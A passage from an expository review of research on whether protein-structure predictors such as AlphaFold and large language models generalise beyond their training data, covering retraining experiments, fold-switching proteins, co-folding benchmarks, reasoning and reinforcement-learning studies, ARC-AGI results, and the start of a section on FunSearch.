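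## Tests of AlphaFold and its successors on proteins unlike known ones

AlphaFold 2 did well at CASP14 on structures missing from its training data, but that data probably included proteins with the same overall shapes as most of them. Harder tests withhold whole kinds of structure from training, or change a protein in ways that evolution never did.

### Training without most of the known structures

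In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) retrained their open reproduction of AlphaFold 2 many times on reduced data. This was practical because the network reaches about 90% of its final accuracy in 3% of the full training time. Their accuracy score runs from 0 to 1 and compares the distances between amino acids in the predicted and true structures.

A network trained on the full data, about 132,000 distinct experimental structures, reached 0.83 early in training. One trained on 10,000 randomly chosen protein chains scored above 0.81, and one trained on only 1,000 chains scored 0.64. The first AlphaFold, trained on over 100,000 chains, had a median score of 0.62 at the 2018 contest, though on different proteins.

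A random selection keeps much of the variety in the data, so the researchers also removed whole groups of structures. They used a standard classification of protein domains, which has four classes based on helix and strand content, 42 architectures based on how these pieces are arranged in space, and 1,385 topologies based on how the chain connects them. They withheld 100 topologies in one set of runs and five architectures in another, and trained on all or some of the rest. They also switched off templates so that the network could not receive a withheld structure as input.

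Even the networks with the least varied training data, one of which had trained on a single architecture, scored close to 0.6 on the withheld kinds. To compare the runs with each other, Ahdritz and colleagues also tested them all on one set of recently solved structures:

| Share of the remaining groups used in training | Topologies | Architectures |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.79 | 0.76 |
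| 10% | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 5% | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The variety of the training data mattered more than its quantity. A network trained on about 6,400 chains from a tenth of the topologies was less accurate than one trained on 5,000 random chains.

In the most extreme runs, one network was trained almost entirely on helical proteins and another almost entirely on proteins made of strands. Both scored above 0.7 on domains that contain both helices and strands, though they made the mistakes one would expect. For example, the network trained on helical proteins failed to form proper sheets in TMED1, a human protein domain built from strands, and put a small helix in part of it. Its prediction was still partly right, but "mostly helical" proteins do contain a few strands from which the network could have learned.

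Ahdritz and colleagues think the network learns mainly from local patterns, such as short fragments and single helices, which recur in proteins with very different overall folds. If so, a fold withheld from training is out-of-distribution as a whole, but most of its parts still appear in the training data. The order in which the network learns fits this explanation. After 1,000 training steps, it scored above 50 out of 100 on stretches of ten amino acids but below 10 on whole proteins, and the gap narrowed later.

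The network also received a multiple sequence alignment for every test protein, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would predict a new fold with no known relatives. The briefly trained networks reached good accuracy without the learned energy function that the fully trained network appears to have, so good accuracy doesn't require one.

AlphaFold 2 also predicts shapes that nobody has observed. According to *Investigating the ability of deep learning-based structure prediction to extrapolate*, Bordin and colleagues found 25 new superfamilies, or groups of related domains, among more than 365,000 high-confidence predictions. The network therefore does more than copy structures from the archive. However, many of these shapes are supported only by the network's own confidence score, and experiments must confirm them before they fully count as new results.

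### Designed proteins with no natural relatives

Designed proteins are better evidence because laboratories have tested many of them. Biohub (2026), a research organisation, reports using its own structure predictor, ESMFold2, to design proteins that attach to five targets in cancer and immunology. The designs that passed laboratory tests bound tightly and specifically, and their sequences had minimal similarity to any in public databases. Biohub takes this as a sign that the model is not retrieving known binding proteins.

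General-purpose language models can now do some protein design. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes proteins that GPT-6.2 designed using only reasoning and code, although specialised models helped to supply the sequences and select candidates for testing. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, a summary of a report in *Nature*, states that about 11% of the designs bound to their targets and that some scientists suspect the models of partly reproducing their training data.

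Laboratory tests can reliably identify which candidates work, so an 11% success rate can be useful to a designer who can make and test many of them. It would be a poor rate for predictions that nobody tests. A new sequence also does not necessarily fold into a new shape. A binder might consist of a few ordinary helices in an unusual arrangement, and Ahdritz and colleagues' explanation would then be enough to account for its success.

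OpenAI acknowledges that its models are still clearly weak at predicting complete protein structures. Zheng (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, found that general coding agents predict structures reasonably well when they can search databases of sequences and structures, and much worse when they can't. When the agents chose among their own attempts, they did barely better than chance.

### Proteins that switch between two folds

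Some proteins have two different folds. The tail of RfaH, a bacterial protein that helps control which genes are active, is a bundle of helices until the protein attaches to a particular piece of DNA and the enzyme that reads it. The tail then refolds into a sheet of strands. A program that had learned which shapes are stable should be able to find both folds.

In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested 92 proteins that switch between two folds. Both folds of each protein were in OpenFold's training data, and so probably in AlphaFold 2's. The researchers generated more than 280,000 predictions using several versions of AlphaFold and two methods that alter the sequence alignment to bring out other shapes. They counted a protein as a success if each of its folds matched at least one prediction,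 and 32 proteins (35%) met this standard. AlphaFold 3 on its own predicted both folds for only seven proteins.

Missing information can't fully explain this. For 56 of the proteins, earlier work had found evidence of both folds in the alignments, but AlphaFold 2 missed a fold in 35 of them.

The team generated about 280,000 further predictions for seven proteins outside the training data. Five were distant relatives of RfaH, and the only success was the one whose sequence is closest to RfaH's. The sixth was Sa1, a designed protein that changes fold with temperature. The seventh, BCCIPα, has a sequence 80% identical to that of BCCIPβ, another human protein, but a completely different structure. AlphaFold mostly predicted BCCIPβ's structure for it.

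Seven cases are too few for one success to establish a lower rate than 32 in 92, and nobody has shown that BCCIPα switches folds. A test on RfaH's tail is more convincing. In experiments, the tail folds into a sheet when separated from the rest of the protein. Chakravarty and colleagues gave AlphaFold 2 only the tail's sequence, with no alignment, and let the network run once. All 25 predictions were bundles of helices, the shape the tail has in a known structure of the whole protein. This is memorisation in the strict sense, because the network reproduced a stored shape where a different one was correct.

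The confidence scores did not help identify correct predictions. With the more successful of the two alignment methods, about 30% of all predictions matched neither known fold, but the share was nearly 70% among the predictions ranked highest by confidence. The researchers also applied Roney and Ovchinnikov's method of ranking structures, which had worked well on decoys. It picked the more stable of a protein's two folds half the time, no better than chance. If AlphaFold 2 has learned an energy function, it is not accurate enough to compare two real folds of one protein.

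Retraining a network removes the need to guess what was in its training data. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* describes CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that Bryant and Noé trained without the alternative shapes of its test proteins. CFold predicted 57% of those shapes correctly, mostly where the change was small or moderate, such as two domains turning relative to each other. In *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations*, Schafer and Porter (2024) tested CFold on eight fold-switching proteins from six families. It consistently failed on proteins whose second fold was missing from its training data.

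### Binding sites altered so that a molecule no longer fits

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models on proteins with ruined binding sites. Their main example was CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged amino acids help hold it in place.

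The researchers made three versions of the protein, replacing all 11 amino acids that touch the ATP in each. The first used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes the side chains that held the ATP. The second used the bulky phenylalanine, which should fill the site. The third gave each position an amino acid with very different properties. In physical simulations, ATP remained bound 61% of the time in the original protein and 42% of the time in the glycine version, but never in the other two.

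All four models left ATP in place in the glycine version, but the simulations often did too, which weakens this result as evidence against the models. The other versions provide stronger evidence. Some predictions shifted in response to the phenylalanine, but two models left the ATP entirely inside the filled site, and several structures had overlapping atoms. With dissimilar amino acids, the models still put ATP in the original site.

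CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, so the models could have memorised it. But the same thing happened with the protein MEK1 bound to a drug-like inhibitor, a structure that none of the models had trained on. Three of the four had placed the inhibitor correctly in the unaltered protein, and they barely moved it after any of the changes. Masters and colleagues then altered 285 further complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. The model kept the molecule in its original position in more than half of the complexes that it had predicted correctly before the change.

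The models responded more to changes in the small molecule. When the researchers added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which weakens its binding to the protein, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out of the binding pocket. A model called Chai-1 moved it out after the first group. Masters and colleagues praise Chai-1's result as the expected response, but in their own simulation the glucose was still bound 81% of the time with one methyl group, and this fell to 6% only with two.

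Their explanation for the results on the altered proteins is that a few mutations hardly change which related sequences and templates a database search finds. The models therefore receive almost the same evolutionary information as before, even though the binding site it describes no longer exists. The training structures may add to the problem, because they mostly show molecules that do bind and so give a model few examples from which to learn when binding fails.

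### Accuracy and similarity to known complexes

Drug designers often work with molecules unlike any in the archive. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) present Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of 2,600 complexes released after the training cutoff of AlphaFold 3 and three similar models. They scored each complex by its similarity to the closest one in the training data. The score multiplies the share of the binding pocket that the two have in common by how closely their molecules overlap in shape and chemical features. If 80% of the pocket matches and the overlap is 50%, the score is 40 out of 100.

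All four models became less accurate as similarity fell, and the trend held for every subset and measure the researchers tried. Even for dissimilar complexes, the models usually found the right pocket and predicted most of its shape well. Their errors were in how the new molecule sits in the pocket.

Standard tests can hide this weakness. AlphaFold 3 places about 81% of molecules correctly on PoseBusters, a widely used benchmark, but Škrinjar and colleagues found that 87% of the complexes in that benchmark have a similarity above 50.

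To check whether dissimilar complexes are simply harder to predict, the researchers used a conventional docking program, which fits a molecule into a protein's pocket using a physics-based formula. Given the protein's true shape, the program did about equally well at every level of similarity. The true shape is not available when predicting a new complex, so this is not a fair comparison with AlphaFold 3, but it suggests that the physics of unfamiliar complexes is no harder. For complexes similar to known ones, copying the molecule's position from the closest training example came fairly close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy.

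More training data helped only to a limited extent. Boltz-2 trained on over 25,000 more archive entries than its predecessor, so more of the test complexes resembled something in its training data, but it was no more accurate at a given level of similarity. The models did somewhat better on unfamiliar complexes when the molecule itself was common in the archive, as with close relatives of amino acids. Škrinjar and colleagues attribute this partly to training on complexes of proteins bound to one another. This training may also help explain why designed proteins can bind to new targets while drug-like molecules remain difficult.

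Recent CASP contests have added little evidence about proteins unlike known ones. The CASP16 organisers obtained unreleased complexes from drug companies, but these were few, many had close templates, and most of the relevant deep learning methods were not entered. CASP17 ended in Rome in November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. Its system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their candidates. These rankings cover whole categories, so they don't show how accuracy changes with novelty.

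### Newer models on unfamiliar complexes

Isomorphic Labs (2026), Google DeepMind's drug-design company, reports the largest improvement, for its own system, IsoDDE. It states that IsoDDE more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the Runs N' Poses complexes with a similarity of 20 or less. Dubach gives the figures as 50% for IsoDDE and roughly 23% for AlphaFold 3. In another test by the company, IsoDDE was given only the sequence of cereblon, a protein that helps cells dispose of damaged proteins, and located both the long-known binding site and a hidden one that researchers had only recently found by experiment.

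Outside scientists were impressed by IsoDDE but could not examine its method. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off's exclusive new AI*, Mohammed AlQuraishi, one of OpenFold's developers, calls it a major advance and singles out the results on unfamiliar molecules. Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals points out that nobody outside the company knows how much private data contributed. If IsoDDE's training data included private structures similar to the test complexes, those complexes would be more familiar than their scores suggest. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubts that private data was essential, because his own team is making gains with public data.

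Training on private data can improve predictions. According to Inc. Russia, five drug companies jointly trained OpenFold3, an open counterpart of AlphaFold 3, on 20,167 of their confidential structures. The model then predicted more than half of 1,056 test complexes accurately, up from about a third before the extra training. Without a breakdown of the results by similarity to the training data, it is unclear whether the model got better at unfamiliar complexes or whether the added structures made fewer of the test complexes unfamiliar.

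Results also vary greatly between proteins. *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026) reports tests that the British project OpenBind ran on its own model, which builds on OpenFold3. For an enzyme from the virus EV-A71, at least one of 25 candidate predictions was correct in 92% of cases. For another enzyme, FatA, the figure was 28%, and a rival model reached 39%. For the enzymes that copy the genetic material of the dengue and Zika viruses, success was below 8%. The dengue and Zika enzymes are flexible and unlike the training data, and the models often chose the wrong pocket or gave it the wrong shape. Further training on structures of the same proteins with small molecular fragments attached brought uneven gains.

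For ordinary proteins, AlphaFold 2 could use the evolutionary record in its alignments. None of these models has this help with drugs, because evolution left no record of how proteins bind molecules invented by chemists. The archive doesn't fill this gap. In Diamond Light Source's *OpenBind's first data and model release marks a milestone*, AlQuraishi says that protein–drug complexes still lack a dataset equivalent to the one behind AlphaFold 2.

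Predictors can handle a new sequence, or a new arrangement of familiar pieces, because what they learned about the pieces still applies and an alignment of related sequences often supplies the remaining information. They are unreliable when a binding site has changed and no longer matches the evolutionary record, when a protein has a second fold that they rarely produce, or when a molecule binds in an unfamiliar way. IsoDDE may have improved predictions of unfamiliar binding, but it reportedly still fails on about half of the least familiar complexes.

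## Tests of language models on tasks unlike their training data

### The claim that language models only interpolate

Some researchers think AlphaFold mainly retrieves and adapts known structures, and many people hold a similar view of language models. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, François Chollet calls a language model an "interpolative database". He thinks training on web-scale text leaves the model with millions of small text-processing programs, and that a prompt selects among them. If someone asks how to sort a list in Python and wants the answer in pirate speech, the model retrieves what it has stored about sorting and then applies a program that changes the style. According to Chollet, the model can't solve a problem with no direct equivalent in its training data, even a simple one.

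One of his examples is a trick question. For a few months after ChatGPT came out, it answered that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because its training data often included the version with one kilo of each. This is memorisation, like AlphaFold's predictions for the tail of RfaH.

Jeremy Howard, whose work in 2018 helped to start today's language models, took a milder view in a podcast interview in March 2026. He also thinks they can't go far outside their training distribution, but he thinks the distribution is so large, and there are so many ways to interpolate within it, that nobody yet knows the limits. His example is a C compiler, a program that turns C code into machine instructions, which Anthropic's model Claude wrote in the programming language Rust. The training data contained many compilers and plenty of Rust, so Howard regards the result as an interpolation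 between the two. Mathematicians have told him much the same about AI solutions to open problems.

Chollet and Howard disagree about what it means to recombine familiar elements. Chollet thinks that everything new is a recombination of familiar elements, that intelligence is largely the ability to recombine them on the spot, and that a trained network can't do this by itself. Howard thinks language models recombine things very well, but he counts this as interpolation. A program that joined two known techniques for the first time would therefore be evidence against Chollet's view but not against Howard's.

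Both views are hard to test on a commercial model with undisclosed training data, because people can attribute any success to similar examples in the data and any failure to their absence. To avoid this, researchers have to decide in advance which tasks count as unfamiliar. They can train small or date-limited models on known data, choose subjects people have written little about, or invent new tasks and keep them secret.

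### Combining steps that a model has learned separately

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained language models from scratch on strings of letters, so the researchers knew exactly what was in the data. The models learned two operations, replacing each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet and moving the first letter to the end. They also learned to write out the intermediate steps before the answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning.

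Shifting each letter of APPLE 13 places through the alphabet gives NCCYR, and then moving the first letter to the end gives CCYRN. Doing the two operations in the opposite order gives PPLEA and then CCYRN, so their order doesn't affect the result. Moving the first letter to the end twice gives PPLEA and then PLEAP.

Zhao and colleagues trained models on three of the four possible pairs of operations and tested them on the fourth. The models were always right on the trained pairs. When the missing pair was the move operation applied twice, their written reasoning was always right, but their final answer was right in only 0.01% of cases. The researchers also trained models on the two different operations in only one order and tested them on the opposite order. These models' final answers were always right, but their written steps were always wrong, apparently because they followed the order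 they had learned.

Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters to reach four. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, got much better results on a similar task. They used strings of six symbols and five operations, such as reversing a string or removing duplicates. They started from Qwen3-4B, a model that had already learned from ordinary text, and trained some versions only on single operations and others on chains of three. At each step, the model wrote down the current string and the operations still to do. For comparison, other versions had to give the answer directly. These were the percentages of correct answers:

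| Training | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps, written out | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Single steps, answer only | 10.9 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Three-step chains, written out | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| Three-step chains, answer only | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |

The models could also use operations in longer tasks after training on them only in isolation. When the researchers kept reversal in the single-step training examples but left it out of all the longer chains, accuracy on nine-step tasks was 87% with written steps and 6% without.

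Written steps help because they turn an unfamiliar task into a series of familiar ones. A model that has never done a nine-step task can still do each step if the page in front of it looks like a step from its training. Liang and colleagues use this idea to limit how large the error can be. A chain can go wrong only if some step goes wrong first, so if each of nine steps fails at most 1% of the time, the whole chain fails at most 9% of the time. Their version of the limit uses the loss:

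loss on the whole task ≤ (B × k / log 2) × (sum of the average losses on the steps)

B is the largest possible loss on one token (a word or piece of a word), and k is the number of tokens the model writes per step. The factor of log 2 arises because the model picks the token it rates most probable. If that token is wrong, the right one had a probability of at most one half, so the loss on it is at least log 2. The average loss over the k tokens of that step is then at least log 2 / k, so if the average loss across all steps is small, only a few steps can be wrong.

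The limit holds only if what the model writes contains everything the next step needs and the steps resemble those in training. When Liang and colleagues removed the list of remaining operations and other information from the written steps, average accuracy on seven-step tasks fell from 85% to 68%. Failure to meet the second condition probably explains the decline in the top row of the table. If every step had the same chance of success regardless of the length of the chain, 91.8% accuracy on three steps would imply about 77% on nine, but the model scored only 22%. It had trained on lists with a single operation, so a list of nine was unfamiliar.

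Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error, but theirs doesn't predict failure. The limit includes a penalty that grows with the difference between the training and test distributions. For wholly new combinations, the penalty is twice the largest possible loss, so any model would satisfy the limit, including one that solved all of them.

Liang and colleagues started from a model with ordinary language training, but this can't fully explain their better results, because Zhao and colleagues saw similar failures when they fine-tuned two existing models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The format and variety of the training examples probably matter as well. With only three pairs of operations to learn, a model can fit the data by learning a separate procedure for each pair, without learning the general rule of carrying out each named operation in turn. The models quickly learned to handle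 the missing pair when Zhao and colleagues included about 15 examples of it in every 100,000 training examples. Their result shows that a language model can fail to combine steps it has learned, but not that language models in general can't combine them.

### Programming in obscure languages

Nobody can retrain the largest commercial models from scratch to check such results, but the models can be tested on subjects that must be rare in their training data. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses programming languages that people invented as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. In Befunge-98, the code lies on a grid and the computer can read it in any direction. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, Unlambda builds everything by combining functions, and a Shakespeare program reads like the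 script of a play.

These languages can all express any computation that Python can. Sharma and Chopra set 80 problems, ranging from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, and gave five leading models the documentation of each language. A solution counted only if it passed all six tests. The table shows each language's best score across all models and methods, and the number of public projects tagged with its name on the code-sharing site GitHub.

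| Language | Projects on GitHub | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| JavaScript | 648,084 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

The models solved only problems from the easiest quarter. Three worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the best result, solving nine easy problems in Befunge-98 when it could run its program and revise it up to five times.

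The models clearly knew how to solve the problems, since the best of them solved every one in Python. They failed to apply this knowledge in an unfamiliar language, as one would expect from Chollet's description. But lack of training data is not the only explanation. The models did better in Befunge-98 than in Brainfuck, even though Brainfuck has over 20 times as many projects, and they solved nothing in Whitespace, which also has more projects than Befunge-98. The languages are also awkward by design, as Sharma and Chopra acknowledge. Adding two numbers, for example, takes much more care in Brainfuck than in Python.

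The programs also failed in different ways. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 mostly wrote valid code, but it often did the wrong thing, for example because it was off by one memory cell. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of its programs had syntax errors that kept them from running. Models can do better when an obscure language resembles a common one. Sharma and Chopra cite an earlier study in which examples in the prompt raised accuracy in Pyth, a language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%.

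GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, so newer models may well do better. A model that could write and test its own Python-to-Brainfuck translator would also need to master the obscure language only once, rather than for each problem.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

After training a language model on text, developers improve it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This resembles the way AlphaGo Zero learned from winning games, so one might expect it to take the model beyond the human text it started from.

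In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They gave each model many attempts at every problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, which reveals solutions that the model can find but rarely does. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts will probably fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

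The models did better on single attempts after reinforcement learning. But when both versions had tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up with the reinforcement-trained ones and then overtook them in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one set of mathematics problems, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems when both versions had 128 attempts. In another run, reinforcement learning raised single-attempt success on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

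Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on 25 very hard problems from a school mathematics test that it had answered correctly at least once. They found a valid solution to 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the model's success. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already produce. Training on a stronger model's written reasoning, however, did increase the number of problems a model could solve.

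This evidence is strong for the models and problems they tested, but the conclusion depends on the number of attempts allowed. A player who picks legal Go moves at random would eventually play every game that AlphaGo Zero has won, without being skilled. Yue and colleagues recognise this and allowed a realistic number of attempts, at most a couple of thousand per problem. We can't learn much from their method about solutions that are far rarer. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 20% of the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in ten million attempts. If training raises the rate per step to 95%, it will solve the problem about 60% of the time. In practice, that training gives the model the ability to solve the problem, even though it could already do each step some of the time.

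Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that reinforcement learning produces new skills by combining known steps. Their models had to predict what functions do to strings of text. After learning individual functions, the models learned through reinforcement learning to apply one function to the output of another. Yuan and colleagues count this as a new skill rather than the activation of an old one.

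Later studies suggest that language models learn to combine skills only under certain conditions. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills. They often solved more than 69% of problems that needed one skill, but almost always failed when a problem needed two together. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on chains of three to five small algebra problems when the earlier training data contained chains of two. It brought no improvement when the earlier data contained no chains, even though the model could solve the individual problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

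These results fit together if reinforcement learning can build only on successes the model already achieves occasionally. A model that never completes a chain gets no reward to learn from, but one that sometimes completes a short chain can become reliable at short chains and then start to succeed at longer ones. AlphaGo Zero improved in similarly small steps. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum (problems set in a planned order) can take a model beyond what it could do before.

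Reinforcement learning can also help models with combinations of skills that were not in their training data. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 9 can make 42 as 3 × (5 + 9). After reinforcement learning, models could solve games with more numbers than they had trained on and find solutions with structures new to them. They remained weak on solutions with the complicated part to the right of the operator, such as a − (b − (c − d)).

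### ARC-AGI and puzzles with unfamiliar rules

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI), released in 2019, to test whether a system can handle unfamiliar rules. Each task shows three or four pairs of small grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed outline with colour. The test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, and none requires knowledge of language or facts.

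Between 2019 and 2025, developers scaled up language models roughly 50,000-fold, but the scores of models without extra reasoning rose only from 0% to about 10%. Chollet expects his readers to score above 95%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, reached 76% at about $200 per task and 88% at more than $20,000 per task. Chollet regards this as the first sign of real fluid intelligence in a machine. His description of a static database therefore applies to a trained network on its own, but not to a system that searches for a solution or adjusts itself while working on a problem.

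By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5% on the original test and 95.8% on a harder second version, according to *Results*, a table from ARC Prize, the organisation Chollet co-founded to run the tests. A third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games without instructions, so a player has to find out by trial what each move does and what the goal is. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many moves it needs compared with people. Humans can solve all the games, but the leading models scored below 1% when *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the games in March.

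| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models, March 2026 | below 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6, July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an adapted setup that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In this setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even when set to do no extra reasoning. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%, according to ARC Prize's table of results, which does not list the setup used.

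Some early failures on ARC-AGI-3 were failures of memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the standard setup. GPT-5.6 completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. Someone who saw only the original result could easily have concluded that the game's rules were too unlike the training data for the models to work out.

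GPT-6 Astra also learned quickly. In the adapted setup, it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games. Astra used a compact notation in its notes for objects, rules and plans. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote small programs for each game, including one that compared its predictions with what happened on the board.

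The games in the test are secret, so a model can't have memorised their solutions. This makes it hard to maintain the strong claim that current language models are helpless without a direct equivalent in their training data. Howard's view is compatible with the scores, because people built the games from familiar elements such as mazes, guards and moving objects. But if every new combination of familiar elements counts as interpolation, so does learning the rules of an unfamiliar game faster than most people do.

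### What practice on similar tasks may contribute

Developers can't train on the secret games, but they could create thousands of games similar to the public examples and use reinforcement learning on all of them. The secret games would then be new to the model but no longer out-of-distribution. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that earlier versions of the test became vulnerable to this as training data expanded to target them directly. Developers have not disclosed enough about their training to show how much this contributed to the 2026 scores.

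Experience with a particular kind of task seems to matter a great deal. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. The two scores measure different things, and poor memory accounts for part of the gap, but even tripling the lower score would leave it far below the higher one. Skill at the puzzles evidently did not make the model good at the games. The later rise could reflect better general learning, direct practice or both. A more informative test would measure how well a model does on a new kind of task on the day the task appears, before anyone has had time to train for it.

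Training on one kind of task can improve a model's performance on others. Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, trained two small models on larger models' solutions to abstract puzzles, such as finding which statements must be true to satisfy a logical formula. They then tested the small models on tasks in ordinary language, including detective stories and factual claims from Twitter and Wikipedia. Accuracy rose by up to 14.6 percentage points. The puzzles contained no facts about the world, so the models must have learned something about how to reason, though some of what they learned may have been the larger models' general problem-solving habits.

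ARC Prize does not regard the near-perfect scores as proof of general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move in the same position always has the same effect. A player can try a move and see at once whether a guess about the rules was right, but much of what people ask language models offers no such feedback.

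## New results from generating candidates and checking them: mathematics and code

Mathematics and programming give feedback as definite as the ARC-AGI-3 games do, because a computer can check a proof step by step, or run a program and measure how well it performs. With such a checker, even a language model that is usually wrong can produce correct results that nobody had found before. By late 2026, these results included solutions to some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

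### Sutton's argument that imitation is not enough

In a 2026 talk, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that a model trained only to imitate examples can't make genuine discoveries. According to The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026), he called the claim "new and possibly controversial" and applied it to every large language model.

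His first premise is that discovery requires producing different options, testing them and keeping the ones that work. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that he sees this pattern in evolution, the scientific method, planning and search. AlphaGo's tree search is a clear example because it does all three.

The second premise is that imitation supplies variation but no evaluation. A language model can write a hundred different answers to a question, but training it to predict text doesn't give it a way to identify the valuable ones. Sutton concludes that the credit for a model's good output usually belongs to the training material, and that nothing ensures its truly new output is good.

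If one in 1,000 of a model's new ideas is right, anyone who takes a single idea on trust will almost certainly be misled. With a reliable checker and 5,000 attempts, the chance of finding at least one right idea is over 99%. But if 90% of the new ideas were right, a checker would add little. Sutton's conclusion therefore needs the further premise that a model's unfiltered new outputs are mostly wrong. How often they are wrong depends on the model and the task.

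Sutton counts AlphaFold among the systems capable of true discovery, along with AlphaGo, AlphaProof and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. But AlphaFold 2 calculates a structure directly and selects only among a few finished predictions. Sutton could reply that the evaluation happened in training, when the loss compared predictions with structures determined in the laboratory. A language model's training loss also compares each prediction with the word that came next, so by that reasoning language models would count too.

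Claude Code is an awkward example for a different reason, because it is a language model that can run programs and read the error messages. The Context argues that Sutton's own examples contradict his verdict on language models. The Decoder interprets him as criticizing models that don't evaluate their output while they are being used. On that reading his argument is much stronger, but it applies to few leading systems, because developers now train leading systems with rewards as well as imitation and often give them tools for testing their work.

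Models can also evaluate their own drafts. A model that reasons at length may try an approach, notice a mistake and start again, which involves all three of Sutton's steps. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics or equipped to search through proof strategies. Outside mathematicians checked the proof only after it was finished, so they didn't steer the model towards the solution, though they were selecting to some extent, since OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems.

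### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, describes FunSearch, a 2023 Google DeepMind system that strictly separates variation from evaluation. One of the problems was to find large cap sets. In eight dimensions, a cap set is a collection of lists of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2, that contains no line. Three lists form a line if, at every position, their digits are either all the same or all different.

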